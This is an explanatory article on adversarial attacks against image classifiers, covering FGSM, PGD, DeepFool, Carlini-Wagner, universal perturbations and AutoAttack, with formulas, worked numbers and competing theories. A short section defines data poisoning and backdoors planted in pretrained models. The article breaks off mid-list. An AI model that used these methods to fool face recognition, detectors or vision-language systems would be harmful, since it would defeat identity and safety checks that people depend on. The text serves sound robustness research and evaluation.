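# Adversarial perturbations against image classifiers and the security of reused public datasets

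## How image classifiers are built and where they can be attacked

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "dog", "truck" or "stop sign". Companies use classifiers, and systems built from the same parts, to sort photographs, screen uploads, check identities and read road signs. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture, or to an object in front of a camera, that someone computes to make a classifier return a wrong result. An input containing such a change is called an adversarial example. In the best-known cases, a person sees no difference between the original and altered pictures, but the model classifies the altered one as a different object with high confidence.

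Most developers train their classifiers on one of a handful of public collections of labelled images, or adapt a model already trained on one. Products from unrelated companies can therefore share a dataset or a starting model, and an attack that works on one product may work on others. How likely that is depends a good deal on what training does and on what a developer keeps when adapting an existing model.

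### From pixels to scores

A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. In an ordinary image file, these are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Many classifiers first shrink the photograph to 224 × 224 pixels, so the input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.

The classifier is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In current systems the formula is a neural network, which is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class. A standard step called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, raw scores of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for truck become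 probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

Training requires a loss, which Carlini (2018) defines as a measure of how wrong the network is on an input for a given label. For a picture of a dog, the loss is small with the label "dog" and large with the label "guacamole". The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label. In the example above, this is 0.14 for "dog" and 4.14 for "truck".

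The gradient of the loss gives, for each number in the formula, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. During training, a program runs a batch of labelled images through the network, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the input image, with the weights held fixed. Most attack algorithms start from this gradient, which has 150,528 entries, one for each value in the image, and shows which way to change each value to make the answer worse.

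Developers judge the finished model by its accuracy on labelled images that they kept out of training. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, traces the security problem to this test's assumption that training and test images are drawn independently from the same source. An attacker can break the assumption by choosing inputs unlike anything in the training set, and by repeatedly sending an input that the model gets wrong. The assumption is unreliable even without an attacker. When Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, his family could at least identify it as fruit, but a leading vision model returned only the tag "material".

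### Starting from somebody else's model

Suppose a shop wants an app that recognises its 40 products, and has 200 photographs of each. Those 8,000 photographs are too few to train a large network well. ImageNet, a public dataset, is large enough, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes in its standard version. Anyone can download networks already trained on it. A model offered for reuse in this way is called a pretrained model.

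The shop's developer takes one, such as ResNet-50, a widely used network with about 25.6 million weights. Its last layer turns 2,048 intermediate numbers into 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet class, but the shop needs scores for its own 40 classes. The developer therefore replaces that layer, which has about 2 million weights, with a new one that has 40 outputs and 81,960 weights. The other 23.5 million weights stay because they already respond to edges, textures, shapes and parts of objects, which are as useful for telling mugs from kettles as for telling dogs from foxes.

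Fine-tuning is further training on the shop's photographs. The developer can freeze the old weights and train only the new layer, which contains about a third of one per cent of the model's weights, or adjust all the weights slightly. The pretrained model is called the teacher, and the shop's model is called the student. An attacker can download the teacher even without having seen the student.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), states that growing reliance on pretrained models makes organisations more vulnerable. That seems plausible, though the size of the effect must depend on how much of the pretrained model's behaviour survives fine-tuning. A new model that keeps the pretrained layers frozen computes exactly the same intermediate values in those layers as the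 original, but one that has trained for a long time on quite different pictures may not.

### Two points of attack

Once the shop's app is running, an attacker can give it a doctored photograph or put a printed pattern on a product. Both attacks change only the input and leave the model as it was. Security researchers call this evasion, and adversarial perturbations are a form of it.

An attacker can also interfere before the model is finished, by slipping altered pictures or false labels into the dataset or by changing the weights of the pretrained model before the shop downloads it. Data poisoning means altering training data so that models trained on it misbehave. In either case, the attacker may never touch the shop's systems, because the fault arrives inside the model. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. It requires the attacker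 to act at both stages, first corrupting the model and later showing it the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x whose true class is y. An untargeted attack succeeds if the top-scoring class for x + δ is anything except y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it is a particular wrong class t that the attacker chose. Goodfellow gives the example of a door with face recognition, where an intruder has to be mistaken for someone with access and gains nothing if the system mistakes him for a random stranger.

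The vocabulary is not quite settled. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, use "targeted" for an attack on particular users or inputs, and describe the choice of wrong class separately as a "specific" or "generic" error. Writers also disagree about whether an input must fool the model to count as an adversarial example. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, say it must. Goodfellow also counts failed attempts, because if every adversarial example succeeded by definition, nobody could measure how often they succeed.

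The attack success rate is the share of tested inputs on which the attack produces the intended error. If an attack changes 200 photographs and the model misclassifies 150 of them, including 40 that it puts in the class the attacker chose, the success rate is 75% when measured as an untargeted attack and 20% when measured as a targeted one. Papers also differ on whether they exclude images the model misclassified before the attack, so a percentage alone can mislead.

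The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. Vassilev and colleagues justify studying this case as a way to test a system against the worst adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals but may be able to send it images and read its answers. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for very different levels of access. Fenaux and Kerschbaum separate these levels by whether the attacker knows the weights, only the architecture (the layout of the layers), or only a list of candidate architectures, and by whether a query returns all the scores or just the winning label.

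Attackers almost always know something about the classifier they target. As Biggio and Roli point out, someone attacking an image model knows that its inputs are pixels, and someone attacking an animal classifier knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals. If the developers used a public dataset, the attacker may have the same pictures. In their survey of published attacks, Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that information about the model itself has an outsized effect on success, but that attackers who have to work from a different model can make up for most of what they don't know about the target if they know its training data or training process.

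### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers usually limit the size of an attacker's perturbation to a budget, written ε, and measure that size with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single number. The two most common norms are ℓ∞, the largest change to any one value, and ℓ2, the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

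The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank two perturbations differently by size. For example, if an attacker changes the values in a four-value image by 3, −4, 0 and 0, the ℓ∞ norm is 4 and the ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. If the changes are 3, 3, −3 and 3 instead, the ℓ∞ norm falls to 3 but the ℓ2 norm rises to √36 = 6.

Limits on the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms allow very different changes to a full-sized image. A common ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change each value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Changing all 150,528 values by 8 produces a faint grain over the whole picture, with an ℓ2 norm of about 3,104. Turning a 7 × 7 block of pixels from black to white has almost the same ℓ2 norm, but anyone would see it.

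One reason Goodfellow gives for preferring ℓ∞ is that it better separates noise from changes that turn one object into another, whether or not the changes are visible. The budget should exclude changes of the second kind so that an experimenter knows the right answer for each altered image without asking a person to label it. He compared handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of small grey images, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved a 4 by 4.8 in the ℓ2 norm, although it was still a 4, while the nearest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, were only 2.83 apart. In ℓ∞, the noise measured 0.3 and the nearest pair of different digits were 0.76 apart, so the change of digit was correctly ranked as larger than the noise.

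He calls the norm-bounded game "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", meaning that it is convenient to study, and says most real attackers have no reason to stay inside ε. Some laboratory perturbations would be lost if the image were saved. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* shows a widely reproduced picture of a panda that a model classifies as a gibbon, and explains that the change exists in the 32-bit numbers fed to the network but is too small to alter the 8-bit values of an ordinary image file.

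### Detectors, face recognition and image-and-text models

Many deployed systems do more than assign one class to an image. An object detector, such as one a car uses to find pedestrians, returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence. It starts with many overlapping candidate boxes and discards the low-confidence and duplicate ones. An attacker may want the detector to miss an object, mislabel it, or report one that isn't there. Vassilev and colleagues consider detectors harder to attack than classifiers because the perturbation has to work in several boxes at different scales.

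A face recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, called an embedding. It doesn't use a fixed list of classes because most of the people it must recognise were not in the training data. Training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart. To verify an identity, the system compares the new embedding with a stored one and accepts the match if the distance between them is below a threshold. An attacker may try to avoid recognition (an untargeted attack) or to impersonate a chosen person (a targeted attack). To impersonate someone, the attacker must bring the new embedding within the threshold distance of that person's stored one.

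CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, extends the idea to language. It has one network for images and another for text, trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet so that a picture and its own caption receive similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, a user writes the classes as phrases ("a photo of a kettle") and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. The user can change the list of classes at any time, and an attacker can target any phrase. Other developers have built CLIP's image network into larger systems, including chat models that accept pictures, so it can play the same role as the shop's ImageNet model. Vassilev and colleagues report conflicting results on whether combining images with text makes a model harder to fool, and list the question as open.

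### How the problem came to light

Attacks on learning systems are older than modern image recognition. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that spammers could get past simple filters by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. Vassilev and colleagues identify an earlier example from 1988.

Two groups independently developed gradient-based attacks in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues came to the problem from computer security and expected an adversary from the start. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. The software gives each file a score, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. The attack follows the gradient of that score to lower it, while keeping the file within a set distance of the original.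 Against a linear support vector machine, an older and simpler type of classifier, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade detection. An attacker without access to the model did nearly as well by training a substitute, called a surrogate, on 100 files labelled by the target.

Biggio and colleagues also ran their attack on images of handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values each) to show its effect visually, making a classifier mistake a "3" for a "7". They limited the total change to the equivalent of turning about 20 pixels from black to white. The altered digit looked only faintly like a 7, but the classifier reliably got it wrong. Neural networks at first appeared much more robust than the other models. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient gives no direction to follow. The attack worked much better once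 they added a term that drew it towards known legitimate files.

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, was trying to understand what an image network had learned, according to *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Chadha, 2020), a set of notes on a Stanford course. He used the network's gradient to turn a picture of one object gradually into another, but the network changed its answer while the picture hardly changed at all, which looked like a bug. He and his co-authors had expected a network that recognises new photographs well to keep its answer after tiny changes, since such changes cannot turn one kind of object into another. They found instead that a perturbation too small to see could produce almost any answer they chose, and that the same altered images often fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, coined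 the name "adversarial examples" for these images.

The timing explains some of the surprise. Goodfellow recalls that before about 2013, image models made so many mistakes that one more was of no interest, and that a failure of this kind looked strange only once models began to match people on standard tests. Szegedy told Scale AI in an interview that he had found the effect in 2011 and set it aside for almost two years. It came out in a paper meant as a collection of curiosities about neural networks, after several colleagues had withdrawn their contributions as not interesting enough.

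## Computing a perturbation from a model's gradients

Szegedy and his co-authors searched for each perturbation with a general-purpose optimisation program, which took seconds or longer per image. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the search with a one-line formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They derived the formula from a model much simpler than a neural network, one that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results.

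### The best small change to a linear score

The image is a list of n values, x, and the weights are a list, w. The score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, the score becomes w·x + w·δ, so it changes by w·δ regardless of what the picture shows.

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score and may change each value by at most ε, which is an ℓ∞ budget. Each term wᵢδᵢ involves a single value, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The best change is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative, so each term adds ε|wᵢ| to the score. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by εmn, where m is the average of |wᵢ|.

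For example, suppose an image has 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. If ε is 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the score started at −3, and the model converts it to a probability with the two-class version of the softmax, the probability rises from 4.7% to 94.8%.

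Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If the attacker chooses the sign of each change at random, the increases and decreases mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and the standard deviation is √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015. The computed perturbation shifts the score by 388 times that standard deviation, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of values. For a 784-value MNIST digit the ratio would be only 28, so the advantage of a computed perturbation over random noise grows with image size.

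### One step along the gradient

A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss changes almost as if it were. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image then takes the place of w. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the loss on image x with its true label y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image. The attacker's step raises the loss as far as a linear approximation allows. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Either version needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about the same computation as training on a single image.

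FGSM is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A change of that size, a quarter of the range from black to white, is easily visible, but a person can still read the digits. At the same ε, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they trained the digit network on images with random noise of ±ε, it still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images. This fits the arithmetic above, since random noise hardly ever resembles the worst case. They also made the panda image that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labeled a gibbon, using an ε of 0.007.

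The gradient used for a single step is accurate only where the attacker computed it. Many networks divide the space of possible images into a huge number of regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image moving in the FGSM direction tends to cross more of these regions than one moving in a random direction. This explains why one long step can fail to fool the classifier. It is also evidence against linearity as a full explanation of why adversarial examples exist, which researchers still dispute.

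Targeted attacks show the weakness of FGSM's single step most clearly. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) ran FGSM against Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, with wrong classes picked at random as targets. Even though they searched for any ε that would work, the attack succeeded on only 2% of images. Taking many small steps instead of one raised the success rate to 99%.

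### Many small steps

Carlini and Wagner credit the idea of repeating FGSM in small steps to Kurakin and colleagues. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual way to test a classifier, under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. The problem it tries to solve is to find the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. Each step is

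xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. For an ℓ∞ budget, projection just means clipping each value. Suppose a value starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection puts it back to 108. The attacker also clips anything below 0 or above 255. With an ℓ2 budget, projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation in proportion until its length is ε.

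PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a curved loss, which FGSM cannot. Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on a network they had trained to resist attack. They used CIFAR-10, a public dataset of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, and a budget of 8. The network correctly classified 87.3% of test images when they were unaltered, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20. A developer who tested it only with FGSM would have overstated its resistance by ten percentage points. Networks they trained on FGSM images at large budgets had no resistance to PGD.

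The result depends on where PGD starts, so attackers usually begin at a random point inside the budget and may repeat the run from others. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final perturbations were about as far apart as random points, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

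Each step of PGD requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, and each restart repeats all the steps. The strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on their MNIST network used 100 steps and 20 restarts, or 2,000 gradients per image. It reduced accuracy to 89.3%, compared with 93.2% for a single run of 40 steps. PGD can fail regardless of the number of steps if the gradient is zero or the step size is badly chosen.

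### Looking for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD set a limit on the perturbation's size and try to maximize the classifier's loss within it. Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and its size measures how close the image is to being misclassified.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also starts with a linear model. Suppose a two-class model computes f(x) = w·x + b, where b is a constant and the sign of f decides the class. The points where f is zero form a flat boundary, so the shortest path to it is perpendicular. The smallest perturbation in the ℓ2 norm that reaches the boundary is therefore −f(x)·w/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the weights, and its length is |f(x)|/‖w‖. In the example with 150,528 weights, ‖w‖ is 3.88, so an image with a score of −3 is 0.77 from the boundary. To reach it, each value has to change by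 about half the smallest step in an image file.

For a neural network, DeepFool replaces the model with its linear approximation at the current image, moves the image to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the predicted class changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class by dividing the gap between the two classes' scores by the norm of the difference between their gradients. It then moves the image towards the nearest boundary. Finally, it enlarges the perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary.

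On GoogLeNet, the ℓ2 norm of DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's norm, against 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because FGSM isn't designed to keep the ℓ2 norm small and the experimenters gave every image the same ε, set high enough to fool the network on 90% of them. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image and FGSM took 0.08. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds, while the optimisation method of Szegedy and his co-authors took more than 50 to produce perturbations of almost the same size.

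DeepFool always moves toward the nearest wrong class, so in this form it cannot target a chosen one. It is also greedy, taking the step that looks best each time without planning ahead. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss the smallest perturbation, and it often does. On Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner found untargeted perturbations with an average ℓ2 norm of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool.

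Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises two things at once:

‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ)

The first term is the size of the perturbation, and the second measures how far the image still is from the target class t. The function f is the highest raw score among the other classes minus the raw score of t, stopping at zero once t is ahead. If the raw scores are 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for truck, and the target is truck, f is 4. An attacker who wants a more confident error can let f go below zero, down to −κ, so that the search continues until t leads by a margin of κ.

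The constant c sets the balance between the terms. If it is too small, the search barely changes the picture and never reaches the target, while a value that is too large produces more distortion than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find a good value by binary search. To keep every pixel within the valid range without clipping, they write each one as ½(tanh(u) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise over u.

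The attack works much better with raw scores than with softmax probabilities. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on MNIST, including two that differed only in which of these they used to measure the gap between classes. With random targets, the version with raw scores succeeded every time, and the one with probabilities succeeded 44% of the time. Probabilities barely change while the model is confident, so they give the search only a small gradient at the start.

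The same weakness had made a defence called defensive distillation look much stronger than it was. The defender trains a network with its raw scores divided by a constant, such as 100, before the softmax, and removes the division when the network is put into use. With a constant of 100, the raw scores are then about 100 times larger than usual. If the scores in the example were multiplied by 100, the probability of "dog" would differ from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds that difference to zero, so the gradient of the usual loss is also zero. Earlier attacks had succeeded less than 1% of the time against such networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image because it uses the gap between raw scores, which still has a usable gradient.

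Their attack takes a lot of computation. When comparing loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, or 200,000 gradients per image. They say the attack typically takes 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, but no more than a few minutes per image. Like any gradient-based search, it can also get stuck in a local minimum, so they suggest starting from several random points.

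Carlini and Wagner's attack is precise enough that a version for the ℓ∞ norm could move an ImageNet picture to any chosen class by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. Rounding to whole numbers can undo such small changes, so Carlini and Wagner round the image and, where necessary, repair it by changing one value at a time. Their loss has no clear advantage when the maximum perturbation size is fixed. When Mądry and colleagues used it in PGD against their CIFAR-10 network, the network's accuracy was 46.8%, slightly higher than the 45.8% under ordinary PGD.

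### One perturbation for many images

All of these attacks need a fresh computation for every picture, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to almost any image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) builds one from DeepFool steps. The algorithm starts with a blank pattern v and adds it to each training image in turn. If the network's answer has already changed, the algorithm moves on to the next image. If it hasn't, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra push that would change it, adds that push to v, and projects v back into the budget. It goes through the training set several times, until v changes the answer on a large enough share of the images.

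With 10,000 ImageNet pictures and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, they computed one pattern for each of six ImageNet classifiers and tested it on 50,000 new pictures. The fooling rate is the share of pictures whose label changes, whether or not the original label was right. It ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% when they tested a pattern on the network they had computed it for. They then tried every pattern on the other five networks:

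| Pattern computed on | Fooling rate on that network | Average on the other five | Lowest of the five | Highest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% (CaffeNet) | 73.1% (VGG-19) |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% (GoogLeNet) | 73.5% (VGG-16) |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 50.4% | 42.1% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 71.8% (CaffeNet) |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 49.9% | 39.9% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 74.0% (VGG-F) |
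| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 47.1% | 45.5% (VGG-19) | 50.5% (GoogLeNet) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 42.9% | 39.2% (VGG-16) | 46.2% (VGG-F) |

Even the least successful pairing, a perturbation computed on GoogLeNet and applied to VGG-16, changed the label on 39.2% of pictures. Perturbations transferred best between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in their number of layers. All six networks are ImageNet classifiers, so the experiment shows transfer between architectures but does not test transfer between networks trained on different data.

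Some labels change easily, so these rates need a baseline. In a separate test on CaffeNet with an ℓ2 budget, a random pattern changed 10% of labels, while a universal pattern of the same norm changed 85%. The attacker also doesn't need many images. A pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of the labels GoogLeNet assigned to new images.

Most of the computation happens in advance, since a pass through the training set can require thousands of DeepFool runs. After that, attacking a new picture takes one addition and no access to the model. However, the attacker does not choose which wrong label the model gives. GoogLeNet assigned most of the altered pictures to a few dominant classes. Processing the training images in a different order also produces a different pattern that works, so blocking one pattern is not enough. When the researchers trained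 VGG-F further on pictures carrying ten such patterns, a newly computed pattern still fooled it 76.2% of the time.

### Why testers combine several attacks

An attack can fail even when some perturbation within the budget would fool the model. A model's robust accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under attack, is therefore only an upper limit on its true resistance. Researchers who propose a defence usually choose and tune the attack that tests it, and a poorly tuned attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings so that researchers have nothing to tune.

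Two of them are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically. Both start with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and check their progress at set intervals. They halve the step size and restart from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size.

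Croce and Hein also changed the loss. The margin between raw scores that Carlini and Wagner used doesn't vanish when a model is confident, but it changes if a defender multiplies all the scores by a constant. Croce and Hein divide the margin between the true class and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 4, 2 and 0 with the true class on top, their loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change it. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best general setting of ordinary PGD, 54.0% with the automatic step size alone, and 48.5% with the new loss as well, so most of the gain came from the loss.

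AutoAttack runs two versions of PGD. One uses the usual training loss, and the other uses the new loss and targets, in turn, the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation by repeated linear approximation, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, queries the model up to 5,000 times and keeps the changes that help the attack. A model counts as right on an image only if it withstands all four attacks.

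The attacks are worth combining because each one fails badly on some model. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under PGD with the usual loss and 0.00% under PGD with the new one. On another model, FAB did not change any correct answers, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten points. For the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released, the drop was only three points, so their conjecture about PGD was nearly right for their own model, though it was badly wrong for several others.

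AutoAttack became the standard largely because anyone can run it and get comparable numbers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard on it in *RobustBench*. To save time, they run the attacks in sequence and try each one only on images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify. They exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop on each input, because these features can defeat standard attacks without making the model more robust.

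They also added a warning for cases where Square Attack does noticeably better than the gradient attacks, which suggests that the model's gradients are misleading. A model that scored 18.50% under AutoAttack prompted the warning. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut that score to 7.40%, so even AutoAttack can overstate a model's resistance.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is too large, because simple detectors detect nearly all the altered images. This objection is fair for attackers who run AutoAttack unchanged against a system with a detector. But AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who try to evade detectors.

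AutoAttack is still widely used, often in modified form. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, tested a classifier that starts each run from a random internal state, so they used a variant that averages the gradient over 20 runs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack that maximises the margin directly and matches AutoAttack's estimates without multiple restarts. Some researchers use weaker tests to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images, and acknowledges that some borderline images will survive the attack as a result.

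## Why small changes can alter a classifier's answer

Researchers can compute adversarial perturbations reliably, but they still disagree about why the perturbations work. The main explanations concern the near-linear arithmetic of neural networks, the position of the boundaries between classes, fragile patterns in the training images, and how networks pack information into their layers. These explanations overlap a good deal, and most researchers now expect more than one to be partly right.

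### Small effects in many dimensions

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed this vulnerability to linearity, which lets many tiny changes to the pixels add up to a large change in the network's output. If they are right, one step along the gradient should be enough to fool a network, and larger images should be easier to attack.

In practice, FGSM's single step is much weaker than PGD's many small ones. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, take this as a sign that the curvature of the loss matters too. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The arithmetic also assumes that the average weight stays the same as the image grows. If a network spread the same total weight over more pixels, the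 combined effect would not grow.

Another line of theory relies on high dimension but doesn't assume linearity. For certain kinds of data in a space with many dimensions, any boundary between classes must pass close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier can be robust. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends this argument to targeted attacks and reports experiments that support the claim that dimension affects both targeted and untargeted attacks. But dimension alone can't explain the vulnerability because, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, developers have trained fairly robust classifiers on standard datasets without reducing the number of pixels.

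### Boundaries that lie close to every image

Most possible grids of pixels look like static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all such grids. Researchers usually assume that photographs lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that training makes the boundary between classes run close to this surface.

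Suppose there are two classes, cats and guacamole, and the photographs are points on a horizontal sheet of paper in a room. In the dimpled manifold model, the boundary between the classes is a second sheet lying almost flat against the first, rather than the vertical wall one might expect. Shallow dimples in the second sheet pass just below the cats and just above the guacamole. A cat photograph is then far from any guacamole photograph, but a very short step downwards crosses the boundary. The perturbation doesn't look like guacamole because it points away from the sheet that holds the real photographs.

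According to Shamir and his co-authors, the boundary first moves close to the sheet and then bends around individual training examples. They observed both phases in small networks with two or three input values. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell over the first few passes through the data and then levelled off, as their account predicts. However, the distance was already small before training began.

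They also tested the direction of the perturbations. They approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PGD needed perturbations 3.6 to 6.2 times as large when they confined it to directions along the sheet, but only 1% to 3% larger when they confined it to directions off the sheet. This is not decisive evidence that training makes networks especially sensitive in perpendicular directions, because nearly every direction in such a large space points mostly off the sheet. Compared with random directions, the unrestricted perturbations were closer to perpendicular on CIFAR-10 but further from perpendicular on MNIST and ImageNet, so the evidence is mixed.

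To study how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. They repeated this many times and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same class. If a class extends in almost every direction, any picture is close to some image that the network would put in that class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had fewer such directions, down to about 250.

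The measurement is partly circular because the search stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough, the final images are still almost pure noise and vary in almost every direction, which makes the measured dimension high. The correlation also does not show whether lowering the dimension would make a network robust, or whether robustness training changes both.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

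Ilyas and colleagues trace the weakness to the data. Developers train classifiers for accuracy, so a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse the sign of f(x).

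Their main experiment tests whether perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on a public dataset.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, and use 100 steps of PGD to perturb the image towards that class. On CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 budget was 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, so a perturbed cat still looks like a cat.
3. Relabel the image with the wrong class.
4. Train a new model from scratch on these images alone.
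5. Measure its accuracy on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

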